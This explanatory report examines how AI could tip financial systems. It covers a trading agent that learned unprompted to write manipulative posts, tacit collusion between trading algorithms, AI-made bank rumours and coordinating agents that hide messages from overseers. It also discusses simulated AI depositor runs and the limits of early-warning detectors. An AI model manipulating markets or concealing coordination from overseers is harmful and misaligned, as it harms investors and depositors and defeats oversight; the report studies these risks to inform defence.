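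In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent a way to influence others through written posts. The simulation replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how much to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1, which a language model turned into a gloomy or enthusiastic post about the share. A second, simpler trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone.

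Byrd told the agent only to maximize its reward and gave it no information about what its two outputs did. It still learned to slant its posts so that the second trader traded in a direction that helped the agent. Its average profit across the nine securities was about $803 a day, 50 per cent more than the roughly $533 it made in the same market without its posts. Profit was higher for seven of the nine.

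The size of this gain is uncertain. Byrd ran only about 20 trials per security in each condition, and daily profits usually varied by well over $1,000. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2 a day more than before, so nearly all of the extra profit came from elsewhere in the simulated market. Most of the other orders in that market were replayed from historical data, so the traders who had placed them could not react to the agent.

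Byrd also tested the agents on the same hour of data they had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, the agent's average profit was only about $20 a day on data from later the same day. The victim never learned to distrust the feed, although Byrd points out that a smarter one might start to ignore it. On the other hand, a stronger language model would write more convincing posts than the small ones Byrd used, which had 1 and 3 billion parameters. Some of their posts were absurd, such as one that announced a bet on a falling price while predicting a rise.

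These experiments make credible one part of the Bank of England's warning, that a program rewarded only for profit can learn misconduct that nobody described to it. They are weaker evidence for the rest, because neither Byrd's agent nor Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent faced a market that could tip, and both profited from small, temporary price movements.

The warning also fits some kinds of AI better than others. In simulations, language models acting as traders tend to follow their instructions even when this loses money, instead of looking for whatever is profitable. With such a model, the greater danger is that a person will tell it to attack.

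### Coordinating without an agreement

People who attack a market together tend to abandon one another unless they can monitor their partners and punish anyone who defects. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can learn to do something similar to this monitoring and punishment without communicating.

In their model, a few traders know what an asset is worth and profit by buying it when it is too cheap. Their own buying raises the price, so they would all earn more if they all bought less. Suppose two traders know an asset is worth 24 more than its current price, and every unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 8 units and earns 8 per unit. If both hold back and buy 6, each earns 12 per unit. But if only one holds back and buys 6, the other earns the most by buying 9.

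| What the two traders do | Profit of the first | Profit of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 64 | 64 |
| Both hold back | 72 | 72 |
| The first cheats while the second holds back | 81 | 54 |

Cheating earns the first trader an extra 9 once. If the second trader responds by competing for two periods, the first loses 8 in each and ends up worse off than if it had not cheated.

Dou and colleagues replaced both traders with simple learning algorithms and ran the market 1,000 times. When there was little random trading, the algorithms got about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. That raised their profits by about 10 per cent, close to what we would expect from the example.

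Dou and colleagues disturbed the price to find out how the algorithms kept colluding. The algorithms ignored a tiny disturbance. After a larger one, both traded aggressively in the next period, less aggressively in the one after, and then resumed holding back. The collusion disappeared when the researchers hid the previous period's price from the algorithms.

In markets with a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this kind of policing, but the algorithms still avoided trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. After an aggressive strategy lost money through bad luck, an algorithm rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the strategy was better than it looked. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The algorithms earned almost as much this way as they would have by acting intelligently, because they all made the same mistake.

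A group of attackers would need the first mechanism, but the algorithms in this experiment used it to trade less, in a market that could not collapse. A more immediate worry is that collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. A forced sale moves the price further in a less liquid market, so algorithms that collude only to increase profits could bring a market closer to a fire sale.

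The algorithms' slow learning is an obstacle, though a shrinking one. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which at one period per second is between eight months and almost 1,600 years. Firms can train algorithms much faster in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues point out, but the simulation has to resemble the real market. The newer algorithms in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about 14 hours at the same pace. In 36 per cent of Frick's simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. But these algorithms were setting prices for two firms with identical costs and predictable customers, which is much easier than trading shares.

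Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because, as Dou and colleagues themselves say, their algorithms had no agreement and no intent. But other traders lose as much as they would to a real cartel, and the behaviour is harder to stop because, as Dou and colleagues explain, competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. A model that had learned to cause market stress would raise the same difficulty, because Behzadan and Munir's definition of an attack also requires intention.

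### Many accounts with one operator

Fake accounts controlled by one operator can all express the same opinion for as long as the operator wants, as the confederates did in Centola and colleagues' experiment, with no risk of desertion. But the operator would need a huge number of accounts to form a minority large enough to tip a big online community.

AI has largely removed the cost of writing posts for so many accounts. For one academic experiment, Byrd used language models running on local computers to generate more than 650,000 posts about shares. Posts can express the same view in different words, so a platform can no longer rely on finding identical messages.

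*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) considers groups of agents that adapt to one another. It argues that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. A coordinated attack may consist of actions that each look harmless, and agents may hide messages to one another in ordinary text. Such groups could manipulate a market or a social network by exploiting what others don't know. In some cases, even an overseer who read every message could not tell coordination from normal behaviour.

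If that is right, it weakens the defence of looking for links between accounts, which is how investigators often identify an attack, as at Compound. This defence matters in most of the cases so far. Even if messages are hidden, though, investigators may still be able to trace the money. The accounts at Compound had received their tokens from a few sources, and a group of AI-run accounts that needs money must also get it from somewhere.

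Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe these threats as "not yet widely observed in practice" and aim to anticipate them. They show that such groups are possible, but not that they would tip anything. Accounts that only talk also need an audience, and a new account with no followers adds little to what most people see. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, false down-votes attracted more corrections than support. The risk is greater where a few early signals have a large influence, because one or two false choices can start an information cascade and an operator can try many times.

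### AI-made rumours about banks

Two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, tried to measure how well AI-made rumours would work against a bank. They used AI to produce false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed them to people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that of 500 people polled, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent said they were somewhat likely to. The ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025) reports that about 80 per cent said they were likely to share the content.

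The firms concluded that £10 spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits. According to the Cyprus Mail, they combined the average customer's deposits with the price of adverts and an estimate of how many people would see them. They projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to act, and that about £3 million would leave UK banks, or £10 million if people shared the content.

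Saying you would move your money is much easier than moving it. The people in the survey had just looked at alarming material because someone had asked them to, had no reason to check it, and lost nothing by saying yes. A real customer might scroll past the advert, look for the story elsewhere, see the bank deny it, or remember that the state insures the deposit. Some people would also say they were likely to move their money without having seen any rumour, so isolating the rumour's effect requires a comparison group that hasn't seen it.

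The cost estimate multiplies this uncertain answer by several other uncertain numbers. If the £3 million comes from the 405 people, each moves about £7,400. Most people who see an online advert don't click on it. If one viewer in 1,000, rather than 405, moved that sum, the same adverts would move £7,400 in total. If the headline figure were right, a few thousand pounds of advertising could move as much money as savers withdrew from Bulgaria's First Investment Bank after the alarming messages of June 2014.

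That Bulgarian run is better evidence about rumours than the survey is, because people actually withdrew their money. It suggests that messages can prompt withdrawals when a bank's customers already have a reason to worry, which fits the studies of social media and American banks. AI makes rumours easier to produce and more varied, but it does not make a sound bank weak. An attacker's use of AI would therefore be most effective when a bank is already in trouble.

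Revolut's head of financial crime, Woody Malouf, told Reuters that a run of this kind was unlikely but possible. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the story as a hazard because no such run had occurred by February 2025. An incident might also be hard to recognize, since a rumour doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, nor does an anonymous purchase of votes show who or what chose the target.

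### What an attacker would still need

Sceptics can point out that attackers seldom lacked intelligence. Hong Kong's speculators and the buyer of BonkDAO's votes needed a lot of capital. An AI agent that finds a weak currency peg still can't attack it without money. Profiting from the collapse also takes money, since someone has to hold a position that gains from it and cover any losses before it happens.

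Banks and brokers also check who their customers are, so an agent needs a person or company to open its account, and that owner is responsible for how it is used. Opening hundreds of accounts to disguise a large position means passing these checks hundreds of times or finding hundreds of people willing to lend their names.

These objections are strong for large markets but much weaker elsewhere. Most DAOs let people join anonymously, and control of some, such as Term Finance, has been very cheap to buy. Spreading a rumour takes no capital unless the attacker wants to profit from it. Attackers can also steal an account that people already trust, as hackers did with the Associated Press's account in 2013. Breeden regards AI-assisted cyberattacks as the most immediate danger to financial stability, and says freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed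 ones.

Uncertainty about thresholds also gives more protection to targets that are expensive to attack. Speculators who misjudge a central bank's resolve can lose a fortune on a single attempt, while someone who posts a rumour or puts a proposal to a neglected DAO loses little by failing and can try again elsewhere. In Watts's model, a large cascade can take hundreds of attempts to trigger, which would be a lot of work for a person but very little for a program. However, repeated failures alert defenders and make the audience more suspicious.

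Defenders have AI as well. In the Bank of England's survey, 64 per cent of firms used or planned to use it to detect fraud, and 62 per cent for cybersecurity. The Bank expects an arms race and considers the overall effect on financial stability uncertain. Defenders have some advantage because they can see information that attackers have to guess. A bank can see its own withdrawals, for example, and an exchange can see which accounts trade together. But an attacker needs only one weak point, so defenders have to protect them all. Many small DAOs have nobody monitoring them, so better defensive tools will help them little.

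## When the crowd itself is made of AI agents

AI agents can also be part of the crowd that an attacker wants to influence. If people and companies let agents manage their cash, those agents will decide whether to leave a bank or sell an asset. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among the dangers of letting many agents adapt to one another. Feedback between agents can produce cycles, chaos or sudden shifts in the group's behaviour, even if each agent works as intended.

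### Why an AI crowd may tip at a different point

Many agents may run on the same model. The bank in the earlier example tips at the 38th of 100 withdrawals. Suppose a rumour has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each depositor to leave. If the depositors decide independently, about 20 leave, and the number almost never reaches 38. If they all rely on copies of one model that reach the same conclusion, usually nobody leaves, but one time in five everyone does and the bank fails. The average number of withdrawals is the same in both cases.

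Copies of a model don't always agree, because their output is partly random and their owners give them different instructions. But even different models may react alike if they have learned from the same data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of this danger among traders in a speech on 16 November 2026. A flaw that several models share, or false data fed to them, could then disrupt markets more widely. Barr added that few traders yet used generative AI to trade autonomously. In February 2025, he had already warned that it could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025).

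Agents can also act faster than people. Once a system has crossed its threshold, only a quick enough rescue can save it, and agents that move money within seconds leave little time for one.

Finally, agents could remove the inertia that keeps much of banks' funding in place. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a report that three large American banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the asset manager Apollo, AI assistants could soon move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 per cent on average, into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. On $10,000, the difference is at least $320 a year. Many people never get round to switching, but an agent could compare rates and move the money for them.

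This could weaken banks without any panic. Paying 3.3 per cent on $1.6 trillion would cost about $53 billion a year. If the bank in the example had to pay its depositors 3 per cent interest at maturity instead of none, it would tip at the 33rd withdrawal instead of the 38th.

### Fifteen AI depositors and one bank

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested how groups of language models behave when each member's decision affects the others. Their simulation, FRAIL, includes a bank with 15 depositors who decide in each of up to 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Each unit deposited pays 1 if withdrawn early and 1.114 if left until the end. The bank holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which return 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early.

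If everyone stays, the bank can pay them all. It becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 of the 15 units, or 57 per cent. Anyone still waiting at that point gets back about 0.84 per unit. For a depositor who could decide only once, withdrawing would therefore make sense if the chance of failure were above about 40 per cent.

Fu and colleagues ran this game five times with each of seven models. In each run, all the depositors were copies of the same model. They could see the bank's accounts from the previous round but could not communicate. Nobody told them to destabilize the bank, and no attacker was present. The bank still failed in 27 of the 35 runs, or 77 per cent.

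In a second setting, eight lenders chose whether to demand repayment or extend their loans to a borrower whose assets had not yet matured. The borrower defaulted in 83 per cent of runs, nearly always before its first assets paid out. In a third setting, 15 backers had to fund a project together. Only 23 per cent of projects failed to launch, because a backer who hesitated did no lasting damage.

No model was stable throughout. DeepSeek's model never lost the bank but defaulted in all five baseline runs of the lending game, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost the bank every time but avoided default in three runs out of five. With so few runs, these comparisons are rough, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 per cent.

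Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions near the threshold, where coordination decides the outcome, and left out deposit insurance and central bank lending, so the 77 per cent figure doesn't predict how often real banks would fail. But closeness to the threshold can't fully explain the failures, because a stronger bank, tested with four of the models, survived only 3 of 20 runs. By the same arithmetic, that bank could lose about three quarters of its deposits before becoming insolvent.

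The answer format may have contributed to the failures. In each round, each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew its action at random. If every depositor reported only 7 per cent each time, 58 per cent of them would have left after 12 rounds, enough to break the bank. The reported probabilities rose towards 53 per cent, so the agents were not merely hedging, but early withdrawals caused by the format could have alarmed the rest. Fu and colleagues suggest testing a version in which agents choose directly whether to withdraw. Their study also had no human comparison group, so the results don't show that AI depositors are more prone to runs than people.

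### Persuading agents to stay

Fu and colleagues then tried three ways for agents to commit themselves to staying:

- **Paid commitments:** the bank offers extra money to depositors who promise not to withdraw.
- **Unpaid agreements:** the bank asks depositors to promise to stay, and those who sign can leave after one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** depositors form a group and lock in their money. They can see one another's positions and vote to announce the total. Leaving takes three rounds, and nobody can rejoin.

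The table shows how many of five banks survived with each model.

| Model | No scheme | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
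| All models (out of 35) | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |

Coalitions reduced the failure rate from 77 to 26 per cent, and all nine remaining failures involved the two GPT models. In the lending game, unpaid agreements worked best, reducing defaults from 83 to 37 per cent. Paying for commitments was less effective in both games, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's or borrower's debts.

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to early commitments, which gave other agents a reason to stay. Across the bank and lending games, groups that committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for groups that committed at most 10 per cent.

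Confidence is only part of the explanation, however. Once depositors have locked in 6.52 of the 15 units, the others can't withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent unless members leave the coalition or the bank owes extra payments. Coalitions locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round alone, so they worked much like a partial suspension of withdrawals that depositors had chosen themselves. The simulated depositors could easily accept this because none of them needed the money early to pay bills. Real customers would probably want higher interest in return, as they do for fixed-term deposits.

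### Trouble spreading from one bank to another

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks, based on SVB, First Republic and a smaller regional bank, with 50 depositors each. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to choose whether each depositor stayed or withdrew, and to write posts that the depositor's contacts saw in the next round. They based the connections between depositors partly on tweets from the March 2023 crisis.

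Rajan and Ruaño varied the number of customers the banks shared, the number of contacts each depositor had, and a spillover rate that measures how strongly SVB's troubles affected First Republic's depositors. They tested 245 combinations 20 times each, for a total of 4,900 runs. They report a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survived and above which it usually failed.

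The detailed results show a less distinct threshold. With the numbers of shared customers and contacts that best fitted the Twitter data, First Republic failed in 13 of 20 runs even without spillover, and in 17 of 20 at a spillover rate of 0.30. At 0.15, above the supposed tipping point, it failed in 35 to 55 per cent of runs, depending on the other settings.

The results show more clearly that the channels reinforce one another. First Republic failed in 20 per cent of runs with only shared customers, 5 per cent with only the network of contacts, and 65 per cent with both. Shared customers can carry a panic to the second bank, where well-connected depositors spread it.

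In the main simulation with AI depositors, 81.3 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 per cent of insured ones. These figures probably count attempted withdrawals, because the simulated SVB paid out only 30 per cent of its deposits although 93 per cent of its depositors were uninsured. The prompts may have produced some of the difference. The single-bank version included a warning to uninsured depositors that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed, and a statement that depositors were more likely to withdraw if others were worried or had just withdrawn.

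In the first of two checks on their model, Rajan and Ruaño gave the language model the choices from a laboratory experiment. People in that experiment had chosen between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the language model moved towards the safer bank, as people had. It also withdrew early more often, mainly when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than people's. A real crowd of AI agents with this trait would have fewer members who stay when others leave.

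They also compared the simulation with the events of March 2023. The simulation got the order right, with SVB failing first, First Republic usually following and the regional bank surviving. This is weak confirmation because they had scripted SVB's decline, set the withdrawal level at which SVB closed to match the real event, and deliberately limited how far bad news spread to the regional bank.

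When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, the tipping point stayed in about the same place. The tipping point therefore depends mainly on how the banks and their customers are connected, and a human crowd with the same connections might have a similar one. Their study used the language model as a stand-in for people, so it provides little evidence about agents that people would trust with their savings.

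### When a minority of agents refuses to conform

Neither simulation included anyone who was trying to tip the group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested deliberate tipping by having copies of a language model play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. Each copy could see only its own recent rounds, but the group still settled on a shared name. A large enough group of agents committed to a different name could then overturn it.

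The critical mass depended on the model and on the name the group had already adopted. It ranged from a few per cent of the group for one model to well over half for another, compared with about 25 per cent in the human experiment. AI crowds can therefore be much easier or much harder to tip than human ones. A software update could also change a whole population's critical mass overnight.

If an AI crowd uses a model that anyone can access, an attacker can run copies of the model to look for the threshold in advance, which nobody can do with a human crowd. This would remove some of the uncertainty that protects real targets. Developers and regulators can run the same test before the model is released. But a naming game is a poor guide to the exact threshold of a bank, where agents would also have money to lose and different instructions from their owners.

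### Could agents empty a real bank in minutes?

In the November speech, Barr warned that agents might automatically move deposits when they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) reports that bank runs could then play out in minutes. *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) adds that this could happen even if every agent acted legitimately for its owner. Barr also said that a bank may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorized an agent to use their account.

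Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large American banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts, generally because customers had shared their passwords, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without their owners' instructions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. But many banks apparently can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so if agents withdrew money en masse, banks would also struggle to tell an ordinary bank run from an attack.

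Others had already questioned whether agents could cause a run soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositor inertia. Mills reports that several large banks restrict outside agents, and that most have authorized read-only access or are moving towards it. Read-only access would let an agent see an account but not move the money. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo's chief economist may be only slightly premature in expecting agents to push people into higher-paying accounts.

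The sceptics are probably right about households in the near future, because an agent that can only read balances can't move money. But it can alert its owner, who may need only a few seconds to approve a transfer. Inertia protects banks partly because most people aren't watching, and read-only agents would watch on their behalf.

Large depositors, who moved most of the money in March 2023, are a more immediate concern. If their finance departments let agents make payments, a run could happen in minutes, even if most households still had no agent. A bank would then need to arrange its emergency borrowing in advance, because it might not have time to pledge collateral once the run started.

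### Slowing agents down

金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, lists the safeguards that Barr considers necessary, including verified consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

Asking customers to approve each transfer would restore some of the delay that agents remove and help banks identify agents acting without permission. But it would work worst in a panic, when thousands of simultaneous requests to approve withdrawals could frighten customers who had not heard the rumour.

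A technical limit doesn't depend on a customer's judgement. Suppose agents could withdraw at most 10 per cent of a customer's original deposit per day. If every agent at the bank in the example withdrew the maximum, the bank would pass its threshold on the fourth day, which would give the central bank time to lend. But customers could still withdraw by hand, and companies that need to make large payments would want exemptions.

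Neither safeguard addresses the danger that many agents will make the same mistake. Using a wider variety of models could help, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose again that a rumour has a 20 per cent chance of convincing each model, that the models decide independently, and that each serves an equal share of the bank's 100 depositors.

| Number of models | Chance that the rumour breaks the bank |
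|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |

The risk of a run is higher with two models than with one, because either model can make the bank fail without the other. With five, any two are enough. The risk falls clearly below that of a single model only when no small group of models controls 38 per cent of the deposits. Even this calculation is optimistic, because models trained on overlapping data may make the same mistakes, and agents that see others withdrawing may do the same. Fu and colleagues never mixed models in one group, so their results can't show whether a few agents that tend to stay put would keep the others from withdrawing, or whether those quick to withdraw would start a run.

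## Warning signals and surveillance

If AI agents could empty a bank in minutes, its defenders would want advance warning that it was near a tipping point. An early warning signal is a measurable change, such as slower recovery from shocks, that can precede a tipping point. Researchers have looked for such signals in lakes and the climate, and more recently in share prices, bitcoin and adverts for electric cars. Regulators, exchanges and security firms more often watch people for unusual withdrawals, bets, trades and votes.

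### Slower recovery near a threshold

In the equation dx/dt = m − x², a small distance y between the system and its stable state shrinks at a rate proportional to y:

dy/dt ≈ −2√m × y

As m shrinks, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. The recovery rate, 2√m, falls from 2 when m = 1 to 0.2 when m = 0.01, so the time the system takes to cover half the distance back rises from about 0.35 time units to about 3.5.

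Random events constantly disturb real systems, so an observer can estimate the recovery rate from ordinary fluctuations. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this. If the recovery rate is α, readings taken one time unit apart have a correlation of e^(−α). The correlation rises as α falls, because more of each disturbance is still present at the next reading. Disturbances that fade slowly also accumulate, so the fluctuations grow. The variance of the fluctuations is σ²/(2α), where σ is the strength of the disturbances.

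| Conditions (m) | Recovery rate | Correlation between readings one time unit apart | Variance compared with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 10 |

Most of the rise in correlation comes late. When m has fallen halfway to zero, the correlation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.24. With 100 readings, an estimate of either number has a standard error of about 0.1, so an observer could easily miss the difference. Hastings and colleagues likewise point out that most of these methods apply only near the tipping point.

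In principle, the trend can also be used to predict when the system will reach the bifurcation. The square of the recovery rate is 4m, so it falls steadily if m does. If the square drops from 4 to 3 in a year, the system will reach the bifurcation in another three years. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this forecast fails if conditions reverse or change pace, or if the system is still too far from the bifurcation for the simple equation to describe it. The method also needs plenty of good data and small, simple random disturbances. Financial markets meet few of these requirements.

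### Signals before financial crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, looked for these signals in American, German and British share indices. In 115 years of daily data for the Dow Jones, the correlation between one day and the next never showed a strong upward trend, even before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but it rose that strongly in 16 episodes. Five preceded the four big crashes, four preceded smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. Going by the dates in the paper, the useful warnings came between two months and more than four years ahead.

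Variance depends on both the strength of the shocks and the recovery rate, whereas the correlation depends only on the recovery rate. If variance rises and the correlation does not, the shocks are probably getting bigger. Guttal and colleagues therefore think that markets crash through noise tipping, in which growing shocks push them out of a state that is still stable. If they are right, measuring how fast a market recovers won't warn a defender of a crash.

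Their data ended in September 2015, with variance rising strongly in the NASDAQ and German indices. They thought a continued rise could indicate a coming crisis, but neither index had a crash on the scale of 2008 in the next few years.

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) tested three indicators on six series of prices and other market measures from four crises, over two lengths of time. Two of the 36 tests were positive, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5 per cent level. One positive result, before the crisis of 2008, disappeared when they corrected a flaw in how the indicator handles extreme values. The other was a rising correlation in the 200 trading days before the crash of October 1987, but over 500 days the correlation fell. Hong Kong's share index gave no significant signal before October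 1997, when speculators first attacked the currency peg.

Researchers offer several explanations for why warning signals may be unreliable in financial markets. Share prices may not have a stable level to return to, and a single index may reveal too little about a system with many parts. Markets, unlike lakes, also react to warnings. A credible warning of a crisis could make investors sell and so bring the crisis forward.

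### False alarms and hindsight

Researchers often look for warning signals in records they already know ended in a crash, which makes the signals look more reliable than they are. In the small equation, noise can carry the system over its threshold while m stays the same. On the way, the system crosses a region where the pull towards the stable state is weak, so its last readings change slowly and vary widely. Someone who examined only the runs that tipped would see critical slowing down, even though the system had not become any less stable. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings called this error the prosecutor's fallacy in 2012.

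Generalizing from one crash is also risky. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) first found that before the bitcoin liquidations of October 2025, the correlation had risen in measures of traders' positions and orders but not in the price. This suggested that people had been watching the wrong variable. The pattern was almost the reverse in the liquidations of August 2024, and no variable gave the signal every time across seven such cascades between 2022 and 2025.

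The one pattern that did hold was that the balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable before all six cascades for which data existed, whereas critical slowing down predicts that it would become more variable. Garcia Seuma compared these six with 300 ordinary moments. An alarm with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would have caught four of the six, but checking it daily would produce about 18 false alarms a year in a market that had seven major cascades in four years.

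Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested detectors against a required false-alarm rate of 3 to 7 per cent. The market data came from the volatility shock of February 2018 and the COVID crash of March 2020. An alarm based on correlation went off in 5 of 38 quiet periods and before only 1 of 16 collapses. Another, based on how disordered the data were, went off in 14 quiet periods and before 4 collapses. Both therefore went off at a higher rate in quiet periods than before collapses. Mullett's own detector never went off. With only 38 quiet periods, a detector had to give exactly two false alarms to fall within the required range, so missing that range is weak evidence against any one method. The low number of collapses detected is stronger evidence.

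Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 banks, one of which will suffer a run next month. A detector that catches 90 per cent of runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other banks will flag about 51 banks, and at least 50 of them will be fine. Publishing the list might cause runs on some of those 50.

### Machine-learning detectors

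Newer detectors learn to recognize an approaching tipping point by training on thousands or millions of simulated systems. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, compare several of these detectors with their own, TipPFN. They report the chance that a detector rates a system about to tip as riskier than one that isn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

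| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| TipPFN with two earlier records from the same system | 0.84 |
| TipPFN alone | 0.66 |
| An older neural network, from 2021 | 0.60 |
| Rising variance | 0.57 |
| A neural network from 2025 (simulated systems only) | 0.44 |

Scores varied widely around the average. In a simulation of ocean circulation that tips because conditions change too fast, TipPFN scored 0.26 without earlier records, much worse than guessing, and 0.91 with two. With real recordings of brain activity before epileptic seizures, it scored about 0.5 either way. It did better with real data on dying populations of water fleas, scoring 0.83 with two earlier records.

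Earlier records help detection because they show how that particular system behaves as it approaches a tipping point. Researchers can produce such records in the laboratory by letting many populations die out, but a currency peg or a large bank has seldom had even one comparable failure.

A regulator also can't tell from these scores how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on where the regulator sets the alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues write that such detectors remain prone to false alarms, especially with systems unlike those they were trained on. The alarm level is also hard to set. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) presents a model that looks for stress in the correlations between market prices. Its scores moved fairly smoothly around the crashes of 2000 and 2008 but jumped about during the COVID crash, so no fixed level would have suited all three.

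### Why an attacker can get past these signals

Early warning signals depend on a slow approach to the threshold. An attacker who tips a system with one sudden push leaves the underlying conditions unchanged, so there is no trend to detect. Guttal and colleagues expect no warning when a single large shock causes a crash.

The bitcoin cascades fit this. The correlation in the price rose before five of the seven, including those around the collapses of TerraUSD and the exchange FTX, which developed over hours or days. It did not rise before the other two, which followed surprise tariff announcements. Garcia Seuma points out that this distinction came from the same seven cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. An attack planned in secret should resemble a surprise announcement, with no rise in correlation beforehand.

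Du Plessis and colleagues explain that forecasting a fast-changing system requires knowing both its present state and what will happen to it next. If the change is an attack, that means knowing the attacker's plans.

The attacker also chooses when to act. Guttal and colleagues calculated each indicator from the previous 500 trading days, so a one-day attack contributes only one of the 500 readings. Indicators calculated over a shorter window would respond faster, but they would be noisier and give more false alarms. Repeated false alarms may make defenders slower to respond to a real one.

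Signals are more useful against someone who weakens the target gradually before pushing it, because the weakening takes time and may leave a trend. A defender can also respond to them by strengthening the system, whether or not anyone is planning to attack. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* suggests that regulators could use such signals to judge how vulnerable a financial system is to an outside shock.

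### A signal that helps both sides

An attacker would also want to know how vulnerable the system is. In the small equation, the smallest push that tips the system equals the recovery rate, 2√m, so anyone who can estimate one can estimate the other. A real market has no such exact conversion, but if its recovery is slowing because it is nearing a threshold, it is also becoming easier to tip.

Lenton (2020) argues in *Tipping positive change* that the methods that warn of a damaging tipping point can also show when a system is most sensitive to a deliberate push in a desirable direction. If they show that the system is still far from its threshold, reformers know that they must first weaken the existing arrangement, and roughly how much effort is needed. Lenton adds that these warning signals don't show how to intervene, which requires knowing how the system works.

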